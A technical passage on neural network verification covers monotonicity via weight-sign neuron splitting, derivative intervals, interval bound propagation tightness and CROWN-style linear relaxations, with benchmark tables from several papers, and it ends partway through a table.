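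In an ACAS Xu network with a query about a single score, we should thus expect the first five hidden layers to double and the sixth to stay the same size, giving 550 hidden neurons, slightly below the limit of 600. Splitting the neurons in those five layers into four copies instead of two would give 1,050. Elboher and colleagues report 1,200 for their experiments, which is four times the original 300. Neither method splits the inputs, which can feed every copy of a neuron and can remain without a sign.

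Splitting at most doubles the number of neurons, however many layers the network has. Each neuron u needs at most two copies, even if a neuron v that it feeds has also been split. The copy u⁺ takes every edge through which u raises the output, whether the edge leads to v⁺ or v⁻, and u⁻ takes every edge through which u lowers it. A chain of three neurons therefore becomes at most six. If each copy of v needed its own pair of copies of u, the number of copies would double with each earlier layer, and the chain could grow to 2 + 4 + 8 = 14. The bound also depends on the pass going backwards, so that it reaches each original neuron only once, after everything that the neuron feeds has a label.

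The edges multiply no faster than the neurons. When u and v have both been through the split, a positive weight w from u to v becomes two edges, one from u⁺ to v⁺ and one from u⁻ to v⁻. A negative weight also becomes two edges, but they cross over, from u⁺ to v⁻ and from u⁻ to v⁺. For whole layers, let P be the weight matrix with its negative entries set to zero, M the matrix with its positive entries set to zero, and b the column of biases. Two neighbouring layers in which every neuron has two copies then satisfy

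v⁺ = ReLU(P·u⁺ + M·u⁻ + b)

v⁻ = ReLU(P·u⁻ + M·u⁺ + b).

If u⁺ = u⁻ = u, both lines reduce to the original layer, ReLU(W·u + b), because P + M = W.

### What later steps forget

The two copies of a neuron always have equal values in the split network. Their labels do not record this, and methods that use the labels treat the copies as separate neurons. In the running example, y never exceeds 1 and no input gives the copies the values 2 and 0, but a bound that lets each copy range over its own interval has to allow for g(2, 0) = 2. Merging also makes the copies' values diverge, because it can only raise the value of an increasing neuron and only lower that of a decreasing one.

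Once the copies differ in one layer, the difference carries over to the next. Consider a neuron v = ReLU(u₁ − u₂) with u₁ = u₂ = 1, so that v = 0. Suppose some step raises the increasing copies of u₁ and u₂ to 1.5 and lowers the decreasing copies to 0.5. The weighted sum for v⁺ becomes 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the sum for v⁻ becomes 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. The sums differ by 2, although the two copies of each input differ by only 1. ReLU reduces the gap to 1 here, but would leave it at 2 if the bias of v were 1 or more.

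The results are still sound because the separate ranges include every case in which the copies agree, so an upper bound over the separate ranges is also an upper bound for the original network. However, using separate ranges reduces precision and sometimes takes more time. Before any merging, v⁺ and v⁻ are always active together or inactive together, but a solver that does not use this fact may have to examine and reject the two combinations in which they differ.

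Other exact rewritings have the same weakness. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) presents a bound-propagation method that requires nondecreasing activation functions. To cover a function that both rises and falls, the method writes it as the difference of two nondecreasing functions, one that adds up all the rises and one that adds up all the falls. The rewriting is exact, but according to the paper, separate interval bounds on the two parts may be looser.

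How much precision we lose depends on how we rewrite the function. If we treat y in the running example as a function of v alone, the rises add up to min(v, 1) and the falls to ReLU(v − 1). For v between 0 and 2, both parts lie between 0 and 1, so their difference is at most 1, which is the true maximum of y. The copies v⁺ and v⁻ gave an upper bound of 2. Splitting by weight signs gives this looser bound because it counts the full rise of ReLU(v) up to v = 2, including the part that the other path cancels. But it requires only the signs of the weights, while adding up the rises and falls requires knowing where the function switches between rising and falling.

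### The same wiring in the theory of monotone systems

Control theorists derived the two equations for v⁺ and v⁻ differently. *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks* (Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues, 2021) starts from the theory of mixed monotone systems, which separates the increasing and decreasing influences on a system that changes over time. The theory's central tool is the decomposition function, a function of two arguments that is increasing in the first, decreasing in the second, and equal to the original function whenever the two arguments are equal. The function g from the running example is a decomposition function.

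Every function whose slope stays bounded near each point has a decomposition function, and all ReLU networks are such functions, but Jafarpour and colleagues note that an explicit formula is generally hard to find. In a neural network, they obtain one by separating the positive weights from the negative ones. They apply this to implicit networks, which define their hidden values as the solution of an equation instead of computing them layer by layer. Feedforward networks are a special case. They call the result an embedded network, and it has twice as many inputs and outputs as the original. For an ordinary hidden layer, its equations are the ones given above for v⁺ and v⁻.

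Elboher and Liu and their colleagues feed one input to both sets of copies and get the original output back. Jafarpour and colleagues instead feed the upper ends of the input intervals to one half of the doubled network and the lower ends to the other half. The outputs of the two halves are an upper and a lower bound on the original network's output.

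## Signs from bounds on derivatives, and layers other than ReLU

The weight rule does not depend on which inputs a query permits. On a small box, many ReLU neurons are always active or always inactive, which can give an earlier neuron a sign that it lacks elsewhere. A tool can find this sign by computing an interval that contains every slope of the output with respect to that neuron. The neuron is increasing on the box if the interval contains no negative number, and decreasing if it contains no positive number.

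### Multiplying slope intervals backwards

The computation starts with a forward pass of interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron from the bounds of the previous layer. The range of the weighted sum entering ReLU neuron k then determines the neuron's slope interval Sₖ, which is 1 if the sum is never negative, 0 if it is never positive, and [0, 1] otherwise.

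A backward pass then computes an interval Gⱼ for the slope of the output in each neuron j. In the last hidden layer, Gⱼ is the neuron's outgoing weight. In earlier layers,

Gⱼ = Σₖ wₖⱼ · Sₖ · Gₖ,

where k runs over the next layer and wₖⱼ is the weight from j to k. Multiplying an interval by a negative number swaps its ends, so −2·[0, 1] = [−2, 0].

For the running example, y = ReLU(v) − 2·ReLU(v − 1), the result depends on the range of v.

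| Range of v | Slope of ReLU(v) | Slope of ReLU(v − 1) | Slope of y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | increasing |
| 1.1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 2 = −1 | decreasing |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | [0, 1] | 1 − 2·[0, 1] = [−1, 1] | undecided |

Between 1.1 and 2, the two paths from v still have opposite signs, so the weight rule can't label v. The derivative method can, because both slopes are known exactly and the method subtracts the larger effect from the smaller. If we knew nothing about the box, every slope interval would be [0, 1] and the method would certify exactly the neurons that the weight rule labels.

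The proof works even though ReLU has no derivative at 0. When the sum entering a ReLU neuron changes from z to z′, the neuron's value changes by λ(z′ − z) for some λ in its slope interval. Following these changes through the network shows that the output changes by some number in G times the change in v. If G contains no negative number, raising v cannot lower the output, however large the increase.

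A neuron can have a sign even when the method leaves it undecided. The function 2·ReLU(v) − ReLU(v − 1) never decreases, but for v between −1 and 2 the method bounds its slope by 2·[0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2]. A slope of −1 would require the first ReLU to be inactive and the second active, so v would have to be both below 0 and above 1. Splitting the range at 0 lets the method determine the sign, because it then gives a slope of 0 on the left part and between 1 and 2 on the right.

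For hidden neurons, the forward pass must cover every combination of values in the layer's box, including those that no input produces, for the same reason that the definition of a sign must. IBP does this because it lets each neuron in the layer vary independently.

### Tighter intervals

*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reduces the number of undecided cases. Much of the looseness in the bounds arises where an uncertain slope g from the later layers is multiplied by the slope of a ReLU neuron, which can be anything between 0 and 1. If g lies between −1.5 and 1.5, interval arithmetic gives the product an upper bound of 1.5, whatever the value of g. The older algorithm in *RecurJac* (2018) uses this constant bound. Shi and colleagues instead use the line 0.5g + 0.75, which rises from 0 at g = −1.5 to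 1.5 at g = 1.5, and prove that no other straight line gives a tighter bound. Because this bound depends on g, the rest of the calculation can take the later layers into account.

They tested the method on a network that predicts from census data whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 people, they let one feature range over all its values in the dataset and fixed the others. They then counted how often they could prove that the network's confidence in a high income increases with that feature.

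| Feature | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | 95% | 98% |
| Education | 55% | 58% |
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |

Neither method proved a decreasing relationship for anyone. Shi and colleagues conclude that the model learned little monotonicity in capital gains and losses. The low percentages are weak evidence for this, since they could also result from loose bounds.

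### Deciding a sign exactly

An exact verifier can settle the undecided cases. We give it two copies of the suffix network with the same values for every neuron except j, whose value is at least as large in the second copy as in the first. The verifier then checks whether the first copy's output can exceed the second's. If the result is UNSAT, neuron j is increasing.

This can be as hard as verification. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that deciding whether a ReLU network is increasing in a given input is coNP-complete. He credits the result to his earlier paper, *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025), which considers more general monotonicity rules. The 2026 paper gives a more explicit construction.

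The proof starts from a 3-SAT problem with m clauses. Wurm builds a network that counts the satisfied clauses when its inputs z are all 0 or 1, and that never exceeds m − 1 on any real inputs if no assignment satisfies every clause. Subtracting m − 1 and applying ReLU gives a function g(z) between 0 and 1. It is 0 everywhere if the clauses are unsatisfiable, and it reaches 1 if they are satisfiable. The final network is

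ReLU(g(z) − t), for t between 0 and 1.

If g is always 0, the output is also always 0, so it counts as increasing in t. If g(z) = 1 for some z, the output at that z falls from 1 to 0 as t goes from 0 to 1. So the network is increasing in t exactly when the clauses are unsatisfiable.

In this construction the output is always decreasing in t, and the weight rule is enough to show it, but deciding whether the output is also increasing in t is hard. Adding ReLU(t − 1) to the output and letting t go up to 2 makes it just as hard to decide whether t has any sign at all. If the clauses are unsatisfiable, the new output is increasing in t. If they are satisfiable, then for some z the output falls from 1 to 0 and rises back to 1 as t increases, so t has no sign.

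For networks with the usual sigmoid-shaped activation functions, Wurm states that the problem is ∀ℝ-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as deciding whether a given condition on polynomials holds for all real numbers. Nobody has shown that deciding this is in coNP. A tool that uses signs to save work must therefore rely on fast tests that sometimes fail.

### How ReluVal uses the sign of an input

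*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) presents ReluVal, a verifier that bounds the outputs on a box of inputs and cuts the box in half when the bounds don't show whether the property holds. Its forward pass records each ReLU neuron's slope as 0, 1 or the interval [0, 1], and its backward pass computes an interval for the derivative of each output with respect to each input. If the derivative with respect to some input has only one sign on the current box, ReluVal replaces that input's interval with its two end points, because a value in between can cause a violation only if one of the end points does.

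The paper states this for the derivative of a single output, which is enough if the property bounds that output from above or below. If the property compares two outputs, the derivative of their difference must have a fixed sign. That derivative may change sign even if both outputs increase, and checking only the end points could then miss a violation between the end points.

The ReluVal paper compares each of the tool's techniques with plain interval analysis plus bisection. Replacing intervals with end points reduced the running time by 16.91% on average, but reduced the average number of successive cuts by less than 0.5%. The same derivative intervals were more useful for choosing which input to cut. Cutting the most influential input first reduced the number of successive cuts by 10.85% and the running time by up to 96.04%.

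### Two opposite corners and an error term

ReluVal can use monotonicity in an input only if the input's derivative interval excludes either positive or negative values. Meyer's *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity* (2021) also uses intervals that contain both. His formula, like the decomposition functions of Jafarpour and colleagues, comes from the theory of mixed monotone systems.

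Let f be one output, let each variable xⱼ range from aⱼ to bⱼ, and let [Lⱼ, Uⱼ] contain the partial derivative of f with respect to xⱼ throughout the box. We choose two opposite corners of the box, p and q, and an error rate eⱼ for each variable.

- If the midpoint of [Lⱼ, Uⱼ] is zero or positive, set pⱼ = aⱼ, qⱼ = bⱼ and eⱼ = max(0, −Lⱼ).
- If the midpoint is negative, set pⱼ = bⱼ, qⱼ = aⱼ and eⱼ = max(0, Uⱼ).

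With E = Σⱼ eⱼ(bⱼ − aⱼ), every x in the box satisfies

f(p) − E ≤ f(x) ≤ f(q) + E.

To see why, suppose all the midpoints are positive. Adding eⱼxⱼ to f for every j cancels any negative slope, so the new function is increasing in every variable and reaches its maximum at q. This gives f(x) ≤ f(q) + Σⱼ eⱼ(qⱼ − xⱼ), and the sum is at most E. The other cases work the same way. If every variable has a sign on the box, E is 0 and the bounds are the exact minimum and maximum.

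In the running example with v between 1.1 and 2, the slope is −1, so p = 2, q = 1.1 and E = 0. The formula gives the exact range of y, from 0 to 0.9, while IBP gives −0.9 to 1.8. With v between 0 and 2, the slope interval is [−1, 1] and E = 1·2 = 2. Since y = 0 at both v = 0 and v = 2, the bounds are −2 and 2, no better than those from IBP.

Meyer can apply the formula to a whole network or to parts of it. Derivative intervals tend to widen as the derivatives of more layers are multiplied together, which increases E. Applying the formula one layer at a time keeps the intervals narrow but ignores how neurons depend on the same inputs. Since the best choice can't be known in advance, he applies the formula to every run of consecutive layers. A network with L layers has L(L + 1)/2 such runs, so an ACAS Xu network, with seven layers after the input, has 28. For each layer, the algorithm keeps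 the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound from all the runs that end there, and uses them as the starting ranges for later runs.

Meyer compared the resulting bounds with those of IBP and four other methods. ReluVal, Neurify and VeriNet carry bounds forward as linear functions of the inputs. CROWN works backwards with linear relaxations, which enclose each activation function between two straight lines. He reimplemented all five in Matlab without their refinement steps, so the comparison covers only the bounds, not the complete verifiers. The main test used three ReLU networks that recognise handwritten digits, each with 256 neurons per hidden layer and tested on 250 images. The percentages show how often his bounds were at least as tight as the other method's.

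| | 2 hidden layers | 4 hidden layers | 6 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against ReluVal | 80% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Against Neurify | 72.4% | 72% | 58.8% |
| Against VeriNet or CROWN | 70.4% | 54% | 15.6% |
| Time per image, Meyer | 15 s | 36 s | 69 s |
| Time per image, CROWN | 0.78 s | 4.1 s | 10 s |

His bounds were 10 to 1,000 times tighter than those from IBP, but IBP and VeriNet took less than 0.03 seconds per image. On a sigmoid network, his versions of VeriNet and CROWN failed numerically on every image, so they can't be used to judge tightness there.

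On 10,000 small random networks, his bounds were strictly tighter than IBP's in 71% to 79% of cases, depending on the activation function. On 1,000 larger networks, with 5 to 10 layers and at least 500 inputs, he reports 0% for all four activation functions. This is probably because the derivative intervals became so wide that only the single-layer runs still helped, and for those the formula does no better than IBP. On the larger ReLU networks, his bounds were at least as tight as CROWN's in only 0.1% of cases.

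The formula compares better with other methods when the weights are uncertain. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters* (Meyer, 2023) treats every weight and bias as an additional variable with its own interval and derivative. In simulations, this approach gave tighter bounds than an extension of VeriNet's method and used less time and memory.

### Activation functions other than ReLU

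The weight rule and splitting also work for sigmoid and tanh, although merging tanh neurons requires an extra condition. The slopes of these functions are never zero, so raising an increasing neuron that has a path to the output always makes the output strictly larger, which meets Elboher and colleagues' strict definition. The derivative method also works, with slopes between 0 and ¼ for sigmoid and between 0 and 1 for tanh. But a path's contribution never becomes zero as it does when a ReLU neuron is inactive, so when paths affect the output in opposite directions, the overall sign can only be determined by comparing the sizes of their contributions.

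SiLU and GELU, which are common in recent networks, are not monotone. SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) falls from 0 to about −0.278 at x = −1.2785 and rises after that. GELU has a similar dip, lowest near x = −0.75. The weight rule fails for both because raising a neuron's input sum may lower its value.

The derivative method still applies to activation functions that are not monotone, such as SiLU. Meyer's tool requires only the function, its derivative and the two points where the derivative is lowest and highest. SiLU's slope is lowest at −2.3994, where it is about −0.1, and highest at 2.3994, where it is about 1.1. If the input to a SiLU neuron stays between −1 and 2, the slope stays between about 0.07 and 1.09, so the function is increasing over that range. If the input ranges from −3 to 0, the slope interval is about [−0.1, 0.5], which includes both negative and positive values.

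The weight rule becomes usable if we separate the rises of the activation function from its falls, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, do for their interval bounds. For SiLU, with c = −1.2785, one choice is

P(x) = SiLU(max(x, c)) and Q(x) = SiLU(c) − SiLU(min(x, c)).

Q rises to the left of c and P rises to the right, and each is constant on the other side. On both sides, P(x) − Q(x) = SiLU(x). Each SiLU neuron becomes two neurons with the same incoming weights, and an outgoing weight w becomes w for the P neuron and −w for the Q neuron.

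P and Q neurons respond in the same direction to their common input but have opposite effects on the next layer, so any earlier neuron that feeds them has paths of both signs and must be split. One original neuron in a SiLU network can therefore become four (a P and a Q neuron, with two copies of each), compared with two in a ReLU network.

### Pooling, softmax, attention and recurrence

Max-pooling outputs the largest of several values, and raising one of them never lowers the largest. The weight rule therefore treats a max-pooling neuron like a ReLU neuron whose incoming weights are all 1. However, tools that handle only ReLU may rewrite max(a, b) as b + ReLU(a − b). In this form, b has one path with weight 1 and another with weight −1, so the weight rule cannot label b. The derivative method still can, because the slope in b is 1 minus the ReLU's slope, which lies in [0, 1], so it is never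 negative. On a box where a always exceeds b, the method gives a slope of exactly 1 in a and 0 in b.

Softmax turns scores z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The derivative of pᵢ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) with respect to its own score zᵢ and −pᵢpⱼ with respect to any other score zⱼ. Each probability is therefore increasing in its own score and decreasing in all the others. If a query limits one probability, the weight rule can start its backward pass from these labels. If the query only concerns which class has the highest probability, a verifier can drop the softmax layer, because the probabilities have the same order as the scores.

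Signs are harder to obtain when softmax sits inside a network and later layers combine its outputs. Suppose the output is Σᵢ cᵢpᵢ with fixed numbers cᵢ. Its derivative in zⱼ is

pⱼ(cⱼ − Σᵢ cᵢpᵢ),

which is positive if cⱼ is above the current weighted average and negative if it is below. With c = (1, 2, 3), the output is always decreasing in z₁ and increasing in z₃. But z₂ has no sign, because the average can be on either side of 2. Bounds on the probabilities may settle the sign on a box.

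In the attention layers of transformers, the numbers cᵢ are neuron values, and the scores are sums of products of neuron values. The output always increases with each cᵢ, because its slope in cᵢ is the probability pᵢ. But the slope of a product a·b in a is b, so whether the product increases or decreases with a depends on the sign of b. The weight rule can't handle this, because b is not a fixed weight. The derivative method works on a box where b doesn't change sign. If a is between 1 and 2 and b is between −1 and 3, the product always increases with b, but it increases with a when b is positive and decreases with a when b is negative. Meyer's formula can still bound the product on this box, since it requires only bounded derivatives.

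A recurrent network applies the same layer repeatedly, feeding in its own earlier values each time. For a fixed number of steps, we can write the steps out as separate layers and apply the weight rule. The same neuron can then have different signs at different steps. If h₃ is the output and each state is hₜ = ReLU(−0.5·hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), then h₃ is decreasing in h₂, because the weight is −0.5, and increasing in h₁, because the two negative weights multiply to 0.25. Recurrent networks with gates, such as LSTMs, also multiply neuron values. Their memory update has the form f·c + i·g, where c is the old memory and the gates f and i lie between 0 and 1. The result is always increasing in c and g, but it is increasing in f only where c is not negative, so finding a sign for f again requires bounds on c over a box.

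## Bounding the output from the signs of its neurons

If we know whether a function increases or decreases in each variable, we can find its exact range over a box with two evaluations. Most networks are not monotone in every input. Splitting extends the method to these networks and gives the same bounds as interval bound propagation (IBP).

### The corner rule

Suppose a function f is increasing or decreasing in each of its variables, and each variable ranges over its own interval. Then f is largest when every variable in which it increases is at its upper end and every variable in which it decreases is at its lower end. It is smallest when every variable is at the other end of its interval.

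Going from any point in the box to the corner for the maximum never lowers an increasing variable or raises a decreasing one, so f cannot fall, by the lemma on moving a whole layer. The corner lies in the box, so f reaches this value and the bound is exact. The argument for the minimum is the same with the inequalities reversed.

For example, let v₁ range from 0 to 1, v₂ from 1 to 3 and v₃ from 0 to 2 in

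f(v₁, v₂, v₃) = 2·ReLU(v₁) + ReLU(v₂ − v₃ − 1).

Since v₁ and v₂ are increasing and v₃ is decreasing, the maximum is f(1, 3, 0) = 4 and the minimum is f(0, 1, 2) = 0. A box in 50 variables has 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) corners, but the rule still uses only two of them.

If the variables are hidden neurons, the bound is exact for the suffix network over the box but may be loose for the whole network. In the small network, for example, the bound is 5 although the true maximum is 3.

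### Functions without a sign in every variable

Let d(x, y) be a decomposition function of f, so it is increasing in x, decreasing in y and equal to f(x) when y = x. Here x and y can each stand for a whole list of variables. If x lies in the box from a to b, then

d(a, b) ≤ d(x, b) ≤ d(x, x) = f(x) ≤ d(b, x) ≤ d(b, a).

Each inequality comes from changing one argument. The value of d cannot decrease when the first argument rises from a to x, or when the second falls from b to x. The two inequalities on the right follow in the same way. So two evaluations, d(a, b) and d(b, a), bound the range of f.

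If f has a sign in every variable, we can build d by taking the increasing variables from x and the decreasing ones from y. Then d(b, a) is the value of f at the corner where f is largest, and the enclosure is exact. If some variable has no sign, d(b, a) uses that variable's upper end in one place and its lower end in another, although any single input gives the variable only one value.

In the running example, y = ReLU(v) − 2·ReLU(v − 1), splitting v gave the decomposition function g(v⁺, v⁻) = ReLU(v⁺) − 2·ReLU(v⁻ − 1). For v between 0 and 2, the lower bound is g(0, 2) = −2 and the upper bound is g(2, 0) = 2. The true range is 0 to 1, so the enclosure is four times as wide as it should be. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) uses the same function to show that the width depends on the decomposition, since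 another decomposition gives −1 to 1.

### Interval bound propagation as one pass through the split network

IBP applies the corner rule to one layer at a time. The upper bound of a weighted sum therefore uses the upper bounds of inputs with positive weights and the lower bounds of inputs with negative weights.

For a whole layer, let h be the column of upper bounds from the previous layer and l the column of lower bounds. ReLU never decreases, so we can apply it to each end separately. With the positive weights in P, the negative weights in M and the biases in b, as before, the new bounds are

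h′ = ReLU(P·h + M·l + b)

l′ = ReLU(P·l + M·h + b).

These are the equations of the split network, with h in place of the increasing copies u⁺ and l in place of the decreasing copies u⁻. So if we feed the upper ends of the input intervals to the increasing copies of the inputs and the lower ends to the decreasing copies, as Jafarpour and colleagues do, evaluating the split network once gives IBP's upper bound on the output.

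The proof is by induction on the layers. In the split network, an increasing copy receives positive weights only from increasing copies and negative weights only from decreasing ones. So if the increasing copies in one layer equal their IBP upper bounds and the decreasing copies equal their IBP lower bounds, the same holds in the next layer. The output is increasing, so it equals its IBP upper bound. Exchanging the two ends of every input interval gives the lower bound.

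In the running example, IBP bounds ReLU(v) between 0 and 2 and ReLU(v − 1) between 0 and 1. The output therefore lies between 0 − 2·1 = −2 and 2 − 2·0 = 2, as it did with g.

The split network has a sign in every input copy, so by the corner rule IBP computes its exact maximum when the copies can vary independently. IBP loses precision only because it lets the two copies of an input take different values. If all the paths from an input to the output have the same sign, that input needs only one copy. If this holds for every input, IBP is exact on every box.

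Smaller boxes limit how far the copies can differ. If we cut the interval from 0 to 2 into 20 pieces of width 0.1, the running example's highest upper bound over all the pieces is 1.1 instead of 2. But cutting each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network into 20 pieces would produce 3.2 million boxes, so verifiers try to cut only where the bounds fail to prove the property.

### When interval bounds are exact

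*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) studies this question in deep linear networks, which have several weight matrices but no activation functions. A ReLU network behaves the same way on any box where no neuron switches between active and inactive.

Let r be the column of input radii, where a radius is half the width of an interval, and let |W| be the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The true output ranges have the radii

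|W⁽ᴸ⁾ ⋯ W⁽¹⁾|·r,

while IBP gives the radii

|W⁽ᴸ⁾| ⋯ |W⁽¹⁾|·r.

The true radius is computed by multiplying the matrices before taking absolute values, so paths with opposite signs can cancel. IBP takes absolute values at every layer, so the sizes of their effects add up instead. For v above 1, the running example has two paths with the products 1 and −2. The true radius is therefore |1 − 2| = 1 times the input radius, but IBP gives 1 + 2 = 3 times.

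Mao and colleagues call a network propagation invariant if IBP gives the smallest possible output box for every input box. They prove that a linear network with two weight matrices is propagation invariant exactly when, for each input and each output, no two paths between them have opposite signs. This is the same as requiring that the weight rule can label every input for every output. Networks with no negative weights meet this condition, as do some others.

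For ReLU networks, the condition is still sufficient for IBP to be exact, but IBP can also be exact on a particular box where the condition fails. In the running example, the two paths from v have opposite signs, yet IBP gives the exact output range when v is between 0 and 0.9, because ReLU(v − 1) is inactive there.

The condition is restrictive when a network has several outputs. Any two inputs and two outputs correspond to four entries of the product matrix W⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾. Mao and colleagues prove that the network cannot be propagation invariant if the product of these four entries is negative and the two inputs and two outputs all have nonzero weights to or from every hidden neuron.

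Suppose it were propagation invariant. Each entry would then have the same sign as the path through any chosen hidden neuron. The product of the four paths through that neuron contains each of its four weights twice, so it is a square and therefore positive. The product of the four entries would be positive too, which contradicts the assumption.

For example, suppose one output is the sum of two inputs and another is their difference. The four entries are 1, 1, 1 and −1, so IBP cannot be exact for this function if neither weight matrix contains zeros. With zeros, it can be. If one of the matrices is the identity matrix, only one path connects each input to each output, so nothing can cancel.

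If no entry of the product matrix is zero, the signs in one row and one column determine all the others. With 10 inputs and 10 outputs, we can choose only 19 of the 100 signs freely. This restriction doesn't affect a query about a single output, which needs only one row. But combining several outputs into one introduces weights of both signs, which can give an input paths of opposite sign to the combined output.

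### How tight the bounds are in practice

Mao and colleagues define tightness as the true radius divided by the radius from IBP. It is 1 if IBP is exact and close to 0 if the bounds are very loose. For ReLU networks, they use a local version, which compares how fast the two radii grow as a very small box around an input expands. In the running example, local tightness is 1 at v = 0.5 and 1/3 at v = 1.5.

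On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, this approximation differed from exact calculations by at most 0.5% when each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.05, and by at most 2.2% when each could change by up to 0.1.

Interval bounds are very loose for wide networks before training. For a two-layer linear network with n hidden neurons and weights drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, the ratio of the expected true radius to the expected IBP radius is about √(π/(2n)). The true radius comes from a sum of n terms with random signs, which typically grows like √n, while IBP adds the terms' absolute values, so its radius grows like n. With 500 hidden neurons, the ratio is about 0.056.

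Depth makes the bounds worse much faster. For a linear network with L layers, the ratio is at most the two-layer value for its narrowest hidden layer, raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. With six layers and at least 500 neurons in each hidden layer, the ratio is at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002. Making all the weights smaller doesn't improve the ratio, because both radii shrink by the same factor.

Certified training can change this. It uses bounds on the worst possible loss within a box around each training input. If these bounds come from IBP, opposing paths increase the loss even when their effects cancel in the actual output, so training tends to remove such paths. Mao and colleagues prove, under additional conditions on linear networks, that the part of the loss due to the box pushes the weights towards higher tightness.

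They compared several training methods on a four-layer network that classifies small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted disturbance changes the label. The accuracy figures for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers.

| Training method | Permitted change per pixel | Accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
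|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (trains on attacks, no bounds) | 2/255 | 81.2% | 0.001 | not reported |
| COLT (bounds other than IBP) | 2/255 | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% |
| IBP-R (small IBP penalty) | 2/255 | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| SABR (IBP on small boxes) | 2/255 | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP on the whole box | 2/255 | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |
| PGD | 8/255 | 69.3% | 0.007 | not reported |
| COLT | 8/255 | 51.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
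| IBP-R | 8/255 | 51.4% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
| IBP on the whole box | 8/255 | 42.2% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

For both sizes of disturbance, accuracy falls as tightness rises. With the smaller disturbance, the network with the tightest bounds has the lowest certified accuracy. The networks trained with SABR and IBP were checked with a verifier more precise than IBP, so they could be certified without tight interval bounds. With the larger disturbance, the two networks with nearly exact interval bounds have the highest certified accuracy.

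SABR trains on boxes smaller than the permitted disturbance. Mao and colleagues varied the size of these boxes and found that box size affected tightness more than the size of the disturbance did.

They also varied the depth and width of networks trained with IBP. As depth increased from 3 to 13 layers, the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at 7 layers and then fell. As width increased from half to 16 times the standard width, this share kept rising, but by less and less. On test images, wider networks had higher certified accuracy with one exception, although they state that this held in every setting. The exception was an IBP-trained network for disturbances of 8/255, whose certified accuracy fell from 34.17% to 33.98% when its width doubled.

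More recent results on width are also mixed. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks in the 2026 competition that were trained with MTL-IBP, which combines a loss from attacks with a loss from IBP. For each network, the α,β-CROWN verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image for 10,000 images.

| Images and permitted change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
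| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

In their width experiments, the highest certified accuracies Mao and colleagues reported for the same three settings were 63.28%, 34.95% and 21.36%. Timeouts may fully explain the wide network's lower certified accuracy at 2/255, because they rose by more than certified accuracy fell. They can't explain the drop at 8/255, where timeouts hardly changed.

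### Carrying lines backwards

IBP keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, so the bounds it computes for later layers don't account for two neurons depending on the same input. CROWN and DeepPoly instead use linear relaxations to express the bounds as linear functions of earlier values. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes the calculation the two methods share.

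Suppose the weighted sum z entering a ReLU neuron ranges from l to u. If the neuron is always active or always inactive on the box, it is already linear. Otherwise l < 0 < u, and the two lines that enclose ReLU are

- upper line: u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u)
- lower line: αz, where α is any number from 0 to 1.

To find an upper bound on the output, we start with the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer and work backwards:

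1. If a neuron's coefficient is positive, replace the neuron with its upper line. If the coefficient is negative, replace it with its lower line.
2. Write each z as a weighted sum of the previous layer and add up the terms for each neuron there. This gives the coefficients for that layer.
3. Repeat until only the inputs remain, then apply the corner rule to the resulting linear function.

For a lower bound on the output, the two lines in step 1 swap places. The calculation also needs l and u for every ReLU neuron. A tool can get them from IBP, or get tighter bounds by running the backward calculation with that neuron as the output.

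In the running example with v between 0 and 2, ReLU(v) equals v. The sum entering the other neuron is z = v − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1, so the upper line is (z + 1)/2 = v/2 and the lower line is α(v − 1). That neuron has the coefficient −2, so the upper bound on y uses its lower line. With α = 0.5,

y ≤ v − 2·0.5·(v − 1) = 1.

The lower bound uses the upper line:

y ≥ v − 2·(v/2) = 0.

These bounds give the exact range, 0 to 1. Both paths remain expressions in v until the end, so v and −v cancel before we use the range of v. IBP replaces each path with an interval first, which discards the information that both paths depend on the same v.

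The upper bound depends on α.

| α | Upper bound on y | Largest value for v from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | v | 2 |
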